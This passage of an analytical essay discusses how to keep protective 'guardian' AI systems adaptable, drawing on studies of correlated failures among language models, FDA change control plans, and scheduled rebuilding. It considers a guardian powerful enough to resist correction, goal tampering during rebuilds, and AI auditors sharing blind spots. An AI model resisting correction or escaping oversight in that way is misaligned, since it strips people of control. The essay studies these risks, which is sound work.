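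The unit's score is also hard to design. Counting warnings will lead the unit to produce too many, while a good unit scored on real hazards found may get zero for ten years. The makers could secretly plant unfamiliar but harmless problems and measure how many the unit notices. This would give quicker feedback, though over time the unit might become good at finding the kind of problem testers plant.

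The evidence for ambidexterity comes from companies, most of which wanted new products rather than protection. *Organizational Ambidexterity in Action*, a study of thirteen organizations, opens with the complaint that researchers had not yet worked out how senior managers shift resources between the two kinds of work. Separating the two has not been seriously tested against novel hazards, though it seems a sensible precaution. Among the insurers, an even mix of the two was associated with slightly lower returns during the period of large shocks.

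### Several guardians and one shared mistake

Hannan and Freeman argued that a society with many kinds of organization has a reserve of solutions to problems it cannot foresee. Several differently built guardians would provide such a reserve. If one failed against a hazard that people survived, another could take over its work. This would partly restore the process of replacement that is missing when there is only one guardian.

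The benefit of having several guardians depends on them failing at different times. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, borrow the idea of "response diversity" from ecology, where it means that species doing the same job react differently to a disturbance. Two fire services that both use water provide more engines than one, but both would respond to burning sodium with water, which makes the fire worse.

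Engineers tried this approach with software long before language models, by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote on each answer. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested it with 27 programmers and found that the versions failed together much more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). The agents wrote 69 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and 48 passed an entry test.

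Ron and colleagues ran those 48 versions on a million test cases. At least two versions failed on the same case 429 times, against about 115 expected by chance. Many contained the same geometry error. The task required the smallest circle that contains three points, but these versions calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. The error appeared in versions produced with different companies' tools and in different programming languages.

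Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. But one very bad version caused more than half of the single versions' failures, and without it their average would have been about 173. Voting worked well against faults peculiar to one version but poorly against shared ones. Eighteen versions failed between 100 and 1,000 times each. If all eighteen shared a fault, 31% of the possible groups of three would contain at least two of them, and about 32% of the groups did fail.

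In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Groups of three or five programs achieved less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and groups whose programs all came from one model achieved about a quarter of it. Giving the models different instructions made almost no difference, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to get variety from copies of one guardian. The programs' failures also overlapped more on unusual inputs, and a novel hazard is presumably more like an unusual input than an ordinary one.

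Studies disagree on whether more capable models make more similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and this agreement was higher among more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend among 130 models. But in the study by Nogueira and colleagues, stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. The tasks may explain the difference, since there are many more ways to get a program wrong than a multiple-choice question. The strongest models of late 2026 are also much more capable than most of those tested.

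Buying guardians from different companies would not guarantee variety. Tieman and Markou measured similarity between models by compressing pairs of models' answers together, because texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed jointly. They compared 38 models and adjusted for the mix of characters in the answers. The most different pairs had 48% less correlated failure on other tasks than the most similar pairs. Overall, similarity was modestly related to correlated failure, and they have not yet tested whether choosing models this way makes a group more reliable.

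A majority vote among models may miss the right answer even when one of them gives it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of fifteen models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, although some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. A majority vote was right on 84.3%, and the best single model on 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

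The rule for combining guardians' judgements matters as much as the guardians' variety. Suppose five guardians judge independently, and each has a 30% chance of noticing a novel hazard and a 2% chance of wrongly stopping a harmless project.

| Who can order a stop | Chance of stopping the novel hazard | Chance of stopping a harmless project |
|---|---|---|
| A sole guardian | 30% | 2% |
| Any one of five | 83% | 10% |
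| A majority of five | 16% | Less than 0.01% |

A majority vote does worse against the novel hazard than a single guardian would, because the one or two guardians that notice it are outvoted. Letting any guardian act alone catches far more hazards but stops five times as many harmless projects. A compromise would let any one guardian order a short pause and an investigation, but require wider agreement for anything permanent. If the guardians' judgements were correlated, having five of them would help less under any of these rules.

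Guardians could also come into conflict. Tegmark's gatekeeper would treat every other guardian as a second superintelligence, which it was built to prevent. Less extreme guardians might still disagree about whether a technology was a threat or a defence, and each might have the power to act on its view. People would have to decide in advance which guardian gave way, and a slow procedure for settling disputes would bring back the problem of authority that held up the American intelligence agencies.

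### Updates approved before anyone needs them

Reviews slow down change, but reviewers can assess some changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally judges a medical device as it is at one moment and requires another application for significant changes, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. That suits a metal implant better than software that its makers expect to retrain. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device, which lets the manufacturer make the changes in the plan without applying again.

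The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of the changes, an account of how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The December 2024 version gives examples of suitable changes, such as retraining a model on new data of the same type or making it work with another brand of scanner. It recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

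Changes under a plan must keep the device within its intended use. A manufacturer generally needs a new review to make a significant change that the plan does not cover, or to alter the plan itself. A manufacturer that departs from its plan may face legal action, including seizure of the device.

Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease, has gone through such an update. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for ruling it out in people without it. Its developers tested it on patients whose data they had not used in training, and checked that it did no worse than the old version for particular groups of patients.

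Few manufacturers have used predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) so far. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025 had one. The study's researchers could not identify what was holding manufacturers back. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* reports growing use in radiology, where 22 of the 34 AI devices with plans were cleared in 2025. The public summaries of those plans did not include continuous monitoring or the decline in performance that would trigger retraining, and permission to make changes is of limited use if nobody has decided when to make them.

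The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider defines in advance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law does not specify how much detail the provider must give.

A guardian under such a plan could retrain its detectors in days instead of waiting three months for a review. But nobody can list or test the right response to a hazard they have not thought of. Advance approval would speed up changes against known hazards but not against unforeseen ones, so it could strengthen the bias that reviews already have.

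It could also give reviewers time for unusual proposals. Suppose they can review 50 proposals a year, and engineers submit 80 routine ones and 20 unusual ones. If a plan covers 60 of the routine proposals, the reviewers can examine the other 40, including every unusual one. The makers might also approve a few general emergency measures that expire unless people renew them, such as a 72-hour pause on shipments of a suspect material. Nobody would need to foresee the specific threat, but these measures would give a mistaken guardian more ways to do harm.

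### Rebuilding before anything breaks

Advance approval helps little if a guardian's parts depend on each other so heavily that even a permitted change breaks something else. Modular construction is meant to prevent this by dividing the system into parts that exchange only a few well-defined kinds of information, so that engineers can replace one part while the others keep running. In the cascade model, modularity lowers the chance that a change in one unit forces a change in another.

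Modules have drawbacks. Parts that learn together can adjust to each other's weaknesses, and a guardian would lose some performance if its makers prevented that. The divisions also reflect someone's idea of what hazards exist. A guardian with one module for disease and another for cyberattacks might be slow to recognize an attack on the computers that control a city's water treatment, if each module classified it as the other's responsibility. Making one agent responsible for the whole would help, as it did in the sepsis experiment.

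A more drastic design is scheduled rebuilding, in which engineers would train a new guardian from scratch at fixed intervals instead of extending the old one. This would remove accumulated entanglement and restore a network's ability to learn. Because the schedule is fixed, nobody would first have to prove that the old guardian was failing, which might be impossible until a novel hazard arrived.

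How often to rebuild a guardian depends on how risky a rebuild is and how quickly the guardian becomes outdated. Let *K* be the risk of catastrophe that each rebuild adds, *c* the amount by which the yearly risk grows for every year since the last rebuild, and *T* the number of years between rebuilds. The average added risk per year is *K*/*T* + *cT*/2, which is lowest when *T* is the square root of 2*K*/*c*. If *K* is 0.2 percentage points and *c* is 0.01 percentage points, the best interval is about six years. If the guardian becomes outdated four times as fast, the best interval is about three years, so it should be rebuilt only twice as often. Nobody knows the real values of *K* and *c* for a guardian, but under this formula the best rebuilding frequency rises more slowly than the rate at which the guardian becomes outdated.

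No one has directly tested scheduled rebuilding for a protective AI, and the experiment by Ron and colleagues gives a reason for caution. Their agents all started afresh from one specification, and faults still clustered around its difficult or ambiguous passages. A guardian rebuilt every six years from the same job description could repeat the same omission each time. The engineers would need to review the description as well as the code, preferably with people who had not written it.

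### Easier to improve, easier to corrupt

Designs that make a guardian's methods easier to change may also make its goals easier to change. A scheduled rebuild gives anyone who controls the training a chance to insert different goals. An exploratory unit with its own culture may develop different goals from the main body. Using several guardians gives an attacker more targets. Even rehearsal could be misused if someone invented disasters to justify giving the guardian more power.

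One model is the FDA's rule about intended use, which lets a device's methods change while its purpose stays the same. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that a plan for such changes is not blanket permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of a model. But a guardian's purpose is much harder to state than that of a device such as a lung test.

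Suppose a guardian's instructions define a catastrophe as an event that could kill a million people, and an engineer proposes lowering the figure to ten thousand so that the guardian reacts sooner. This would extend the guardian's authority to many wars, epidemics and industrial accidents, even though it looks like a change of method. The makers could require a slower, more public review for any change to what the guardian may act on, and a faster one for changes to its detectors and procedures. Some useful changes would then wait too long, but an error in a detector is usually easier to fix than an error in the goals of a system powerful enough to resist correction.

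### Who could protect the reserve

All five designs keep something in reserve, such as an idle crew, a second guardian or a team ready to rebuild. Each reserve will usually look like a waste. One needed only for a hazard with a 1% chance of appearing each year has an 82% chance of going unused for twenty years. By then, most of the people who argued for it will probably have left.

A guardian could be told to maintain its own reserve, but it might interpret the requirement so loosely that it meant almost nothing, as the fire service did when it tested forty hose nozzles. Its makers would face the same temptation to save money. Even an agreed plan can lapse, as Britain's plan to consider more varied pandemics did. The low uptake of the FDA's plans also suggests that few may use an optional arrangement, even when it would save them work.

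Another AI could audit the guardian, but it might have the same blind spots. Kim and colleagues found that when one language model graded others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, partly because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. The effect was stronger for models from its own company. An auditor would need to differ enough from the guardian to avoid making the same errors, and people would need to check some of its work against real results.

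A regulator can make a manufacturer keep to its plan because courts and police enforce its orders, but they could not seize a guardian that had uncontested military and economic power. Anyone who wanted a reserve would have to secure it while they could still enforce their decisions, and keep it outside the guardian's control. For example, an independent body could own the rebuilding team's computers and pay the exploratory unit from a fund that neither the guardian nor its makers could spend on anything else.

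The length of the commitment matters too. If a legislature votes on the reserve every year and has a 95% chance of renewing it each time, the reserve has only a 36% chance of lasting twenty years. If the legislature votes every five years with the same chance of renewal, the reserve has an 81% chance of lasting that long. Longer commitments also protect a bad reserve, so the body in charge would need the power to change what the reserve contains without the power to abolish it.

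| Design | Cause of rigidity it addresses | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearsing events that have not happened | Success leaves few failures to learn from | Staff time; findings that could help an attacker; no protection from what nobody imagines |
| A separate exploratory unit | Quick, certain results draw effort towards known hazards | Many false alarms; a main body that may ignore the real ones |
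| Several differently built guardians | A sole guardian has no rival to replace it | Duplicated work; shared errors; conflict or more mistaken interventions |
| Change approved in advance | Reviews delay every update | Work on plans that may go unused; a stronger bias towards known hazards |
| Modular construction and scheduled rebuilding | Parts become entangled and networks lose the ability to learn | Some lost performance; risk at each changeover; a regular opportunity to alter the goals |
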